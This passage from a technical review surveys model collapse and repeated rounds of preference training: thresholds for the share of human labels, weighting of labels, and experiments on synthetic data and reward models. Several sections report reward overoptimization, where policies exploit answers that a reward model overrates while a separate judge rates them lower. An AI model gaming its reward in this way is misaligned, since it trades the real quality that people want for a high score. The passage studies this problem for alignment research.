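Dohmatob and colleagues also analyze a scheme in which the synthetic labels improve from round to round, because each model, trained partly on real data, produces the synthetic labels for the next. Unlike $\delta$, the original mismatch enters only once, at the start, and is multiplied by $(1-p)^2$ each round. The remaining error is the noise error of a single batch divided by $1-(1-p)^2$, which is 1.33 times the single-batch error at $p=0.5$ and 5.3 times at $p=0.1$.

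By that formula, a mixture of half real and half synthetic data should eventually do better than the real half alone, which has twice the noise error of a full batch. In their simulation of five rounds, the mixture did worse, and they conclude that the scheme relies mostly on its real data. They also list telling real from synthetic data as a practical obstacle. This is mostly not a problem in preference training, because the developer knows who supplied each label unless a hired labeler secretly uses a chatbot.

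Growing the dataset can even replace real data if the only problem is random error, but it does not reduce $\delta$. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proves that a chain of models can stay close to the truth without new real data if the sample grows fast enough from round to round, and that harder estimation problems require faster growth. In the regression model of the previous section, it is enough for the batch size to grow as the round number raised to any power above one.

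### How much each label counts

The human share is the fraction of labels that people supply, but a developer can also give each human label more weight in training. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, work out the best weight when a new batch of real data arrives every round and earlier batches are no longer available. They define collapse as an error that does not shrink to zero as the batches grow.

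The result follows from a short recursion. Let $s$ be the squared error of a model fitted to one real batch alone, and let each round add $k$ synthetic labels per real one. The developer gives the real batch a total weight of $h$ and the synthetic batch $1-h$. The synthetic batch carries the previous model's error and adds noise of its own, $s/k$. If $V$ is the error at which the process settles, then

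$$V=h^2s+(1-h)^2\left(V+\frac{s}{k}\right)$$

and therefore

$$V=s\,\frac{h^2+(1-h)^2/k}{h(2-h)}$$

With equal amounts of real and synthetic data ($k=1$), the error is smallest when $h^2+h=1$, which gives $h \approx 0.618$, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The error at that point is also about $0.618s$, lower than with the newest real batch alone. Synthetic labels reduce the error as long as $h$, the weight on real data, is above one third; below that, the model would do better without them.

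At $k=9$, when people supply a tenth of the labels, the best total weight on the human labels is 0.28, which gives an error of $0.28s$. Weighting all labels equally gives the human labels a total weight of 0.1 and raises the error to $0.53s$. He et al. find that equal weighting is always worse than the best weighting, and that the loss has no upper bound when synthetic data dominate.

*Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2025) extends the analysis to models with more features than labels, which is closer to a neural reward model. For a model that fits its training labels exactly, the best weight on real labels is again 0.618. With ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, the best weight is always at least one half. The paper assumes that every round uses the same items with fresh real labels, so any part of the signal that a model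 misses for lack of labels stays missing, whatever the human share.

These results apply poorly to a developer who can keep old labels. He and colleagues consider companies that must delete personal data, and say their setting matters most when neither the old data nor a good summary of them is available. Synthetic labels help there because they carry information from deleted real batches. A developer who kept ten human batches and fitted a model to them alone would have an error of about $0.1s$, well below $0.618s$.

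The algebra also leaves out systematic error. Including it changes the best weight, because the earlier limit becomes $\delta(1-h)/h$, with $h$ in place of $p$. Giving human labels more weight can partly make up for having few of them. At a 10% share, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.28 lowers the limit from 9δ to 2.5δ.

With more data, the best weight moves further toward the human labels. In the regression with 50 features, 500 human labels and 500 model labels a round, a systematic error that contributes 0.04 in squared terms each round raises the best $h$ from 0.62 to about 0.72. With 5,000 labels of each kind, the best $h$ is about 0.88, because the noise has shrunk and the systematic error has not. As the batches grow, the best weight approaches 1, which agrees with Dohmatob and colleagues' finding that the weight on mismatched synthetic data should go to zero.

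### Rare outcomes and overconfident labelers

The most demanding thresholds come from a model of what happens to rare outcomes. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that picks one of $n$ possible outcomes, as a language model picks the next word. Each step adds $\mu$ human examples for every synthetic one, so $\mu=p/(1-p)$, and the dataset keeps all earlier examples. The generator samples at a temperature $T$, and temperatures below 1 make likely outcomes even likelier.

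Marchi and colleagues ask how large $\mu$ must be for the generator to end up within a known distance of an equilibrium between the human data and its own output. Earlier work used Euclidean distance, which becomes misleading when the number of outcomes, $n$, is large. If two distributions are uniform over opposite halves of the outcomes, the Euclidean distance between them shrinks as $n$ grows. Their Fisher-Rao distance, a measure designed for probability distributions, stays constant. Using Fisher-Rao distance, Marchi and colleagues find that the human data must increase much faster with $n$ than the earlier bound implied.

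The threshold depends mainly on $q$, the probability of the rarest outcome in the human data. With $T=1$ and no training error, it is roughly $\mu\ge2/q^2$. For two equally likely outcomes, this requires eight human examples for each synthetic one, a human share of 89%. For 1,000 equally likely outcomes, it requires two million human examples for each synthetic one.

The proof needs these figures, but the process itself may need far less. At $T=1$, sampling doesn't distort the distribution, so only the pull toward the human data remains in their equation. Without training error, the generator converges to the human distribution for any positive $\mu$. If training error keeps pushing in one direction by $\eta$, the generator settles at a distance of $\eta/\mu$ from the human distribution. Since $1/\mu=(1-p)/p$, this is the limit from the start of the section, with $\eta$ in place of $\delta$.

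Labeling at a temperature below 1 distorts the fitted gap between A and B. At temperature zero, the model always picks the answer it scores higher, as in the previous section, and the gap grows without limit unless new human labels are added. If people pick A 73% of the time and the human share is $p$, the share of all labels that favor A tends to $(1-p)+0.73p$. The fitted gap should be one point, but at $p=0.1$ it levels off at 3.6 points. Keeping it to 1.5 points takes a human share of about 68%. Drawing the model's labels at random from its own probabilities would remove this distortion without any human labels.

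### Which models supply the labels

Human labels in the policy's training set may not be enough if the labeling model is no longer connected to human data. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent models as a network, with an arrow from each model to those that train on its output. Sources with no incoming arrows, including real data and models that trained on real data once and then stopped, never change.

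Wu and colleagues define collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give. For regression and a broad class of other estimators, they find that a model avoids collapse if every model that feeds it, directly or through others, has some link to a stable source. In one of their examples, a model that trains only on its own output collapses, and so does a second model that trains on both that output and a stable source.

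For preference training, this distinguishes training the policy on human labels from training the reward model on them, which the share $p$ treats alike. A developer might mix 10% human labels into the policy's data while the reward model that supplies the other 90% trains only on its own labels. The policy would then keep inheriting the errors of a drifting reward model. Adding the human labels to the reward model's training data as well connects it to a stable source. A reward model trained once on human labels and then frozen is also a stable source, although the theory assumes that its initial errors are random. If it has a fixed bias toward long answers, the error settles at $(1-p)\delta$, as in the calculation with $a=0$.

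The condition concerns connections and sets no minimum share of labels. Any constant share of labels from a stable source can satisfy it, but a 1% share could still leave an error of 99δ if the labeling model copies its own mistakes.

### Why the thresholds disagree

The published results answer different questions about different training schemes. The table sets out the main ones.

| Result | Real data in each round | What counts as success | Condition |
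|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and colleagues | One fixed set, reused | The model returns to the best its architecture allows | At most half a synthetic item per real one, fewer if the model fits poorly |
| Dohmatob and colleagues, single mixture | One dataset with a fixed mismatch | Error keeps falling as data grow | The synthetic share falls toward zero |
| He and colleagues | A new batch, old batches gone | Error vanishes as batches grow | Enough weight on real data; 0.618 is best for equal amounts |
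| Marchi and colleagues | New data, everything kept | The model stays near an equilibrium | A ratio that rises steeply as outcomes become rarer |
| Wu and colleagues | Depends on the network | Error comparable to training on natural data | No input from models cut off from stable sources |

Much of the conflict disappears when each definition of collapse is applied to the same process. Suppose people supply 10% of every batch, the developer discards old data, and model labels contain only random error. The error settles at 5.3 times that of one batch. This process fails if any increase over the error from real data counts as collapse, but it passes under He and colleagues' definition because larger batches shrink the error toward zero. If the model labels also have a systematic error, the process fails their test at every human share below 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues sort definitions of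 collapse into three families, based on error on real data, distortion of the data distribution, and the value of extra data. Dohmatob and colleagues address the value of extra data, while Marchi and colleagues address distortion.

Filtering and weighting also explain part of the gap. None of the conditions in the table includes the removal of bad synthetic items. In the calculation for systematic error, a filter that halves $\delta$ also halves the limit. With a tolerance of 0.3, this lowers the required human share from 25% to 14%. Marchi and colleagues caution that filtering can delay degradation but takes computing time and is only as good as the checker. When answers can be checked, as in many mathematics problems, a fairly weak outside labeler can be enough.

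### Why none gives a percentage for preference labels

Every threshold depends on a quantity that a developer does not know in advance, such as $\delta$, $c^2$ or the distance between the best possible model and the data. The theorems on generative models apply to synthetic items that enter the training set directly. No result in the table covers how a policy learns to produce answers that a reward model overrates.

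All the results treat the real data as the standard, so every limit above measures distance from human judgment. Any bias in that judgment is an additional error, whatever the value of $p$.

A developer can estimate $\delta$ by having people and the labeling model judge the same pairs. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of human labels, not their share of the total. Suppose the model adds a tenth of a point to the longer of two equally good answers. It then picks the longer one 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. To distinguish these rates at the usual two standard errors, the developer needs about 1,600 human labels on such pairs. That is 80% of a round of 2,000 labels but 0.8% of a round of 200,000.

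## Experiments with generative models: replacing data or adding to it

Since 2023, several groups have measured how much error a model adds each round by training sequences of models on earlier models' output. The models learned to produce data like the "real" data, which was Wikipedia text, photographs, molecule shapes, short stories or exam-style questions. None of these experiments used preference labels, but real data plays the role in them that human labels play in preference training.

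### Replacing real text

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, ran the best-known experiment on replacement. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. For every 64-token passage in the training set (a token is a word or part of one), the fine-tuned model wrote the next 64 tokens. These continuations formed a new training set of the same size for the next model, and so on. The researchers repeated each experiment five times.

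They measured perplexity on real test text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among. When the later models saw no original data, they lost performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This most likely means that perplexity rose from 20 to 28, or by 40%, because Schaeffer and colleagues describe the graph as an early rise followed by a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model.

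So the error did not grow without limit, although the paper's title says that models collapse. Shumailov and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that a model first loses rare cases and later converges to a distribution that looks little like the original. Later models in the sequence wrote more text to which the first model gave a high probability, but also some passages that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while a model five generations later wrote about something "translated into more than 100 languages".

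The prompts came from the real text in every generation, so the later models always kept some connection to it. But the models generated text by beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. This narrows the data in the same way as a labeler that always picks the answer it scores higher.

In a second run, each new model also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. The size of the benefit is uncertain because this run trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

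### A fixed real set or fresh real data

The closest parallel to the choice between retained and fresh human labels comes from Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. They trained image generators from scratch in every round, including one for photographs of faces and one for handwritten digits, and varied which real images the later rounds could use. They measured the distance between generated and real images, and the quality and diversity of the generated images.

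In the first loop, every model after round one trained only on synthetic images. Distance from the real images rose, and quality and diversity fell within five rounds. By round ten the digits were illegible. The faces developed a cross-hatched texture that grew stronger each round, possibly a by-product of the network's architecture. This texture looks like the systematic error $\delta$ from the previous section, since the same network adds the same flaw every time.

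Alemohammad and colleagues also ran this loop with a bias toward typical images, because developers often keep the outputs that look best. The images stayed realistic, but diversity disappeared faster, until the digit model produced little more than one version of each digit. Of the experiments in this section, this one is most like using a labeling model that consistently favors certain outputs.

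The second loop added synthetic images to a fixed set of real ones. Quality and diversity still declined, but more slowly, and the cross-hatching was fainter. Gerstgrasser and colleagues interpret the plateau in this loop's face experiment in the opposite way from Alemohammad and colleagues.

The third loop added new real images in every round. With enough of them, quality and diversity did not degrade, and the end result did not depend on the starting model. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) summarizes the three loops and states that only the one with fresh data avoided degradation.

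*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes mitigating degradation, where the error levels off above that of the first model, from preventing it. It classifies accumulation as mitigation. In the earlier work it reviews, preventing degradation required information from outside the loop, either fresh real data or a verifier that checks the synthetic data.

The image experiments probably understate how much fresh preference labels add to retained ones. A new batch of face photographs resembles the first, so it helps by averaging out sampling error. Fresh preference labels do this too, but they also cover answers that the policy could not write in round one.

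### Accumulation in text, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested accumulation on three kinds of neural network. The main test used TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data came from language models. The researchers trained models with 9 to 126 million parameters, each from scratch and for one pass over its data. From round two on, the latest model generated a new dataset as large as TinyStories, which either replaced the old data or was added to it.

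The table gives the test loss, the logarithm of perplexity. A loss of 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6, and 2.91 to about 18. The "equal volume" column is the control for dataset size from the regression theory, in which all the data come from the latest model.

| Model and setting | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulation | Round 4, equal volume | Round 4, replacement | Round 10, replacement |
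|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.18 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Same, sampling temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | not run | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Same, one fifth of the data | 2.56 | 2.28 | 2.91 | 3.21 | 3.72 |
| Llama 2, 126M parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | not run | 2.23 | not run |

In the first row, replacement is 0.65 above accumulation by round four. Data volume alone closes 0.21 of that gap, about a third, and keeping the old data closes the rest. Volume also closes about a third of the gap with one fifth of the data. The linear regression formulas predict that it would close about three quarters by round four. Keeping old data therefore mattered more for these networks than the theory implies, probably because a small network makes the same kinds of mistakes however much text it generates, so training on more of that text does not correct them.

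Accumulation even lowered the loss below that of round one, which cannot happen in the regression model. The drop may come from longer training rather than from anything new in the synthetic stories. The accumulated set in round four was four times as large, so the models trained for four times as many steps. On one fifth of the data, training for three passes instead of one cut the round-one loss from 2.56 to 1.99, which suggests that a single pass left these models undertrained.

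The second test ran for eight rounds and used GeoDiff, a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, with 40,000 shapes from a database of drugs. When synthetic data replaced the earlier data, the loss jumped in the first synthetic round and then barely changed. When synthetic data was added to the earlier data, the loss stayed roughly constant.

The third test is the least favorable to accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, image generators that compress pictures into a short code and rebuild them, on 200,000 photographs of faces. Each round added about 163,000 generated images. Under replacement, the models eventually generated a single face. Under accumulation, the error still rose each round, but much more slowly. The generated faces kept major differences such as gender but rarely showed smaller details such as glasses. The model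 could still represent glasses, as it reproduced them accurately when given a real photograph of someone wearing them.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite another group's experiment in which models deteriorated quickly under accumulation. As far as they can tell, this happened only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as the whole accumulated set. New data then makes up two thirds of every training set. In the calculation for systematic error, the error would grow by $\frac{2}{3}\delta$ every round, whereas equal-sized batches add only $\delta/n$ in round $n$. Accumulation protects the original data only if the developer also limits how much synthetic data each round adds.

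### Accumulation on a fixed training budget

An accumulated training set grows every round, and so does the compute needed to train on it. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens if the developer keeps all the data but can train on only a fixed number of items.

They first repeated the comparison between replacement and accumulation in three new settings. The simplest was a bell curve fitted repeatedly to samples from the previous fit. Under replacement the variance shrinks to zero, so the outputs lose all variety. Under accumulation, for a single variable and $n$ items per round, they prove that the expected variance settles at the following fraction of its original value:

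$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}$$

With 10 items a round, the model keeps about 84% of the original variance, and with 1,000 it keeps 99.8%.

The largest experiment used Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned them for ten rounds on about 12,500 examples a round, starting from HelpSteer2, an instruction-following dataset from Nvidia. The loss on real data rose when new data replaced the old, but stayed bounded when new data was added to the old. The models are much larger than those in the TinyStories test, although both experiments measure how well a model predicts real text.

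For the fixed budget, Kazdan and colleagues kept all the data in a pool and trained each model on a random sample of constant size. In the Gemma experiment, the sample contained about 1,250 original examples by round ten. In all five settings they tried, including pretraining language models on TinyStories, the loss was higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement. It is less clear whether the loss stops growing. Kazdan and colleagues describe "slow and gradual" degradation in their abstract, but write in the main text that the loss typically levels off. Dey and Donoho could not settle this in their simulation either.

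In preference training, a developer can keep every human label and sample only from the model labels. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 human labels in round one, adds 10,000 model labels in each later round and can train on 50,000 at a time. By round twenty, a random sample would contain about 2,500 human labels, or 5%. Keeping every human label would hold their share at 20% as long as training continues. This arrangement resembles the fixed real set in the image experiments, but Kazdan and colleagues did not test it.

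They also found that a small amount of synthetic data lowered the loss when real data was scarce, but any amount raised it when real data was plentiful. In one of their simpler settings, where the task was to estimate the shape of a cloud of points, they attribute the gain to synthetic points that fill the gaps between real ones.

### When a verifier checks every addition

The experiments described so far added synthetic data without checking it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* reports that retraining on synthetic data does not cause collapse if an external verifier, which can be a person or a better model, supplies new information. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a verifier does not guarantee improvement, even when all the original data stays in the training set.

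The experiments used five open models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and four benchmarks of mathematics and science questions. The human data were the benchmarks' human-written training questions. In each round, the current model wrote new questions, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini checked and standardized the answers, and 500 of the questions were added to the training set. All earlier data stayed in the set, and fine-tuning started again from the same base model every round. A control group trained only on the original human data.

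After five rounds, adding questions generated by either of two standard methods had produced worse models than the human data alone, in all five model families. For Llama-3-8B, average accuracy was 43.45% before any fine-tuning and 44.55% with human data only. Adding 2,500 verified questions from the two methods lowered the latter to 43.90% and 43.66%, a loss that accumulating the data had kept small.

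Luo and colleagues attribute the loss to the choice of questions. They found that Llama-3-8B's already strong skills in grade-school mathematics improved, while weak ones such as algebra and time calculations got worse. This evidence is only suggestive, because a language model assigned the skill labels and no expert checked them.

Their own method works against this pattern in two steps. It estimates which skills the model lacks and generates 2,000 candidate questions aimed at them. It then selects 500 on which the model's sampled answers disagree moderately, leaving out questions that are too easy or too hard. This raised average accuracy 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points above the human-only control in every model family. When the method did not target weak skills, Llama-3-8B scored 43.2%, slightly below the model with no fine-tuning. In a longer run with one model, accuracy rose over nine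 rounds by smaller and smaller amounts.

Luo and colleagues infer that verified answers did not cause the gains, because all the methods used the same verifier. The comparison shows that verification alone was not enough, but not that the method would work without it. They acknowledge that training on answers from a stronger model passes on some of that model's ability. No round added new human-written questions, so the study does not show whether 500 of those would have done better than 500 carefully chosen synthetic ones.

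### What carries over to preference labels

In experiments on text, images and molecules, discarding the original data did far more damage than keeping it while its share shrank. A developer who has paid for human preference labels therefore has good reason to keep them in the training set. But except for the benchmark scores in Luo and colleagues' study, these experiments measure how closely a model reproduces a fixed set of examples, which is an easier test than checking whether a judge still picks the right answer.

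Suppose a language model trains on $k$ equal batches of stories, of which only one is real, and learns the mixture perfectly. It then gives every real story at least $1/k$ of the probability that a model of the real stories alone would give it:

$$-\log P_{\text{mix}}(\text{story}) \le -\log P_{\text{real}}(\text{story}) + \log k$$

The penalty applies once per story, whatever its length. With four batches and a story of 200 tokens, it is at most $(\log 4)/200$, or about 0.007 per token. That is too small to notice in the table above, even though three quarters of the model's output would imitate earlier models. This may be why a sampling temperature of 0.3, which makes the synthetic stories much more uniform, left the loss under accumulation almost unchanged. The autoencoders that could reproduce glasses but seldom generated them show the same gap between recognizing real data and producing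 it.

A reward model lacks this flexibility because it must give each answer one score, whoever supplied the label. Suppose people prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time, the labeling model picks it 30% of the time, and a quarter of the labels are human. The fitted probability that the shorter answer is preferred is then $0.25\times 60\% + 0.75\times 30\% = 37.5\%$, so the reward model ranks the longer answer first. The human labels are all still in the training set, but there are too few of them to change the ranking.

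Systematic errors of this kind get little attention in the experiments. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse. This fits the result from Alemohammad and colleagues, who saw diversity fall faster when they favored typical images. But none of these experiments includes a judge who compares two outputs, so they can't measure how quickly a bias in judgment builds up.

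These experiments also don't optimize against a score, which would favor answers that a reward model overrates. In most of them, each model only imitates a sample of the previous model's output, so a mistake enters the new training set about as often as the previous model makes it.

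## Experiments with new preference labels collected each round

A policy trained to raise its score moves toward answers that its reward model overrates. New labels on those answers can bring the scores back down. New photographs and stories did not have to make this kind of correction in the experiments with generative models. Researchers have tested this kind of labeling since 2017, but most tests used a program or a larger model in place of the human judge, and the results from real people are noisy.

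### Labels gathered only at the start

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to play Atari video games and control simulated robots. A judge watched two one- to two-second clips of the agent and picked the one in which better things happened. A reward model learned from these picks to score the agent's behavior, and the agent trained to raise its score. Labeling continued throughout training, so the judge kept seeing the agent's latest behavior.

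People, mostly contractors, supplied 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, which took between 30 minutes and five hours per task or game. On most of the games, their labels worked as well as or slightly worse than the same number of labels from a program that always picked the clip with the higher game score.

The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones mattered, using the program's labels instead of human ones. In one test they collected all the labels at the start of training, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up very long volleys that repeated the same movements. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's situations change as it learns, so a reward model trained on early clips captures only part of the true goal. An untrained Pong agent probably misses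 the ball often and almost never scores, so the early clips would include many lost points and hardly any won ones. Label errors cannot explain the failure, because the program's labels matched the game score exactly.

The successful runs did not spread labels evenly over training. For the robot tasks, a quarter of the labels compared clips from an untrained agent. After that, the rate of labeling fell in proportion to

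$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T+2{,}000{,}000}$$

where $T$ is the number of time steps so far. The rate was down to half after two million steps and a third after four million. This schedule gave the agent a reasonable reward model early on and still left labels for the new situations that it reached later.

For the games, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would carry enough weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the oldest 2,500 were no longer used, including all 500 from the untrained player. Meta similarly favored recent batches when it later trained Llama 3. None of the 2017 tests compared this moving window with keeping every label, so they support collecting new labels but don't show that old ones should be discarded.

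The timing of labels also caused problems in the runs with human labelers. Contractors worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate their labels on a narrow part of a game. On one robot task, progress was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual schedule.

### Letting the reward model choose the questions

Christiano and colleagues also tried to collect labels where the reward model's predictions were uncertain. They trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the labels, and drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed. Each model predicted which clip the judge would prefer, and they showed the judge the pairs on which the predictions differed most.

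Suppose the three models give clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning. The variance of these predictions is 0.107, so the pair is a good candidate. If all three give it 50%, they rate the clips as about equal, and the variance is zero because their predictions are identical. A method that looks for pairs with nearly equal scores would treat this second pair as the most useful.

In the tests with the program's labels, choosing pairs by disagreement led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing them at random. The researchers call their measure a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would improve the agent. Three reward models trained on nearly the same labels may also make the same mistakes. If hardly any early Pong clips show a point being won, all three could give winning a point a similar wrong score, and the method would not prioritize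 clips of won points for labeling.

Other parts of the method made a clearer difference. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from numerical scores. Judging single frames instead of clips would have required many more comparisons for the same result. Both findings concern how useful each label is to a developer, rather than when to collect labels.

### Labels during or before training of a language model

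In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) made the same comparison with a language model and real people. The policy, a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, learned either to continue passages of fiction in a happy or vividly descriptive style or to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers hired through the data-labeling company Scale AI picked the best of four answers to each prompt.

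In the "offline" runs, people judged only answers from the original model, before policy training began. In the "online" runs, they also judged the current policy's answers as it trained, and three quarters of these later labels were scheduled to arrive by the halfway point. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during each online run, each time from scratch on all the labels so far. In this report's terms, the online runs used accumulation with a human share of 100%.

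Scale AI's labelers then compared the finished policies by majority vote of three people on each of 1,024 examples. Ziegler and colleagues warn that evaluating with the same pool of labelers measures how well a policy fits the labelers' judgments, not whether those judgments capture what matters. The table shows how often the online policy won.

| Task | Labels for each policy | Wins for labels collected during training |
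|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit task instead of 64%. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that timing made no difference on the style tasks because they need so little data. A policy trained on 5,000 labels did about as well on the style tasks as one trained on 20,000.

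The summarization results favor fresh labels, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. With 1,024 examples, the standard error from the choice of examples is only about 1.5 percentage points. Variation between training runs with identical settings is a larger source of uncertainty, and the researchers could not estimate it because repeating runs with human labelers was expensive. On the Reddit task, the policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. If variation between runs can produce that result, it could also account for much of the advantage of online labels.

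New human labels also reinforced the labelers' shortcuts. The summarization policies learned to copy whole sentences from the text, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and the instructions did not penalize it. But Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers mainly checked whether a summary was copied, because that is quick. On the Reddit task, two labelers picked the same one of four summaries 46% of the time. Random choice would give 25%, and two of the researchers agreed 61% of the time.

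Quality control became harder as the policy changed. Scale AI built test questions with known answers from the original model's text and hid them among the real ones. Labelers could not tell the two apart at the start of training, but they could once the policy no longer wrote like the original model. The company sometimes identified a poor labeler only after some of that person's labels had trained the reward model. The researchers also abandoned an early version that asked for ratings from 1 to 10, partly because labelers adjusted their ratings to the policy's changing output.

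Ziegler and colleagues concluded that developers should collect labels in batches between rounds of policy training, which gives them time to check each batch before using it.

### Four rounds with a simulated human

Wolf and colleagues ran this batched procedure for four rounds and varied what they did with the old labels. In each round, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for simulating preference training. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, used in place of a human judge, chose between the two answers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the labels had 70 or 160 million. Nearly every configuration ran with eight random seeds.

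The experiments used the same simulated human to supply the labels and to measure true quality, so its scores show how well a policy satisfies its preferences but cannot reveal faults in its judgment.

Every new reward model started from the same base model. By round four, it trained on one of three sets of labels:

- the latest 1,000 labels alone (replacement)
- a sample of 1,000 labels, drawn equally from all four rounds
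- all 4,000 labels joined together (accumulation)

All three schemes did much better in round four than the single-round policy. The single-round policy lost quality sharply once its KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200, and its true score fell below zero. The round-four policies kept positive scores beyond that point. Joining all the labels gave the best results, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The fixed-size sample did slightly better than the latest labels alone, which were tested with only four seeds.

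In this experiment, old labels helped by adding training data and covering earlier answers, whereas the theory attributes their benefit to limiting accumulated errors. The simulated human judged every pair in every round, so mistakes by the policy or reward model did not pass into later labels, and errors did not accumulate even when new labels replaced old ones.

The three schemes partly separate the effect of including older answers from the effect of having more data. The sample and the latest labels each contain 1,000 comparisons, so the small difference between them comes from the older answers. The joined set has four times as many comparisons, and Wolf and colleagues attribute its advantage to the known effect of more data on overoptimization. They did not run a control with 4,000 new labels in the last round, or with 4,000 labels in round one. The study therefore doesn't show how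 much a developer who can afford 4,000 labels would gain by spreading them over four rounds.

The policy's starting point may be another reason why old labels helped. In this comparison, the policy returned to its original state at the start of every round, so it began by writing answers like those in the first round's pairs and moved away from them as training continued. A reward model trained only on the latest labels has no training examples like these early answers. Wolf and colleagues found that in round four, the latest labels alone gave a reward model whose whole distribution of scores was consistently close to the simulated human's. The resulting policies were still worse than those from the joined labels, so a good match on the current answers is not enough.

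Combining the reward models instead of the labels took less computation. The researchers averaged the scores of all the reward models so far, averaged their weights, or used their lowest score. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging scores or weights did about as well as using the latest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score had both come close to matching joined labels by round four.

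For most methods, the gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four rounds whichever options the researchers chose. The reward model's average scores got closer to the simulated human's with each round, but the two score distributions still diverged once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point.

Gao and colleagues' projection roughly predicts these diminishing returns, since its extra term grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The second round adds 0.69 to that logarithm, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. But the projection assumes that every round covers a short distance and continues where the previous one stopped. Wolf and colleagues trained the policy for the full 6,000 steps in every round and got their best results by resetting it to its starting point, so their experiment does not test the projection. The flattening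 could also reflect the limits of very small reward models.

The models are small by current standards, but overoptimization also appears in larger ones. In one run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters. Between training steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating by a separate reference judge fell from 803 to 502. That run does not show whether repeated rounds would help a larger policy as much as a small one.

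### Why the policy should start again

At the start of each round, a developer can continue training the latest policy or restart from the supervised checkpoint, the model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the checkpoint was most robust. The reward model then preserves the progress from earlier rounds, because its training data include the judge's verdicts on earlier policies' mistakes.

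Policies that continued from the previous round often failed. They overoptimized again in round two, and their average true score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. In the same experiments, policies that trained on the same kind of sampled labels but returned to the checkpoint improved every round.

The researchers attribute the failure to lost variety. Long optimization steadily narrows the range of answers a policy writes, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy sometimes produces. If the policy always writes in the same bad style, the improved reward model has no better answers to reward. The new pairs to label will probably also contain two similar answers, so even accurate labels on the policy's latest mistakes would reveal little about what a good answer looks like.

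The KL penalty could not prevent this. Wolf and colleagues set its weight to 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 lowered the policy's reward by only 0.02 points. The penalty also measured divergence from the policy at the start of the current round, which had already drifted, as in repeated DPO.

They also tried starting the next policy partway between the previous policy's initial and final weights. These policies improved steadily on average, and improved more with larger reward models. But the method did not fix the seeds that had strongly overoptimized, and no version of it beat returning to the checkpoint.

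Starting again means that every round must repeat the optimization of the earlier ones, and no policy can build directly on an earlier policy's gains. A developer who stopped each round earlier might be able to continue safely from the latest policy, and Wolf and colleagues recommend early stopping for that reason.

### How a policy shapes its next reward model

In repeated rounds of preference training, people judge the policy's answers, so the policy influences what its next reward model learns. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyze this influence in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* and argue that ordinary preference training ignores it.

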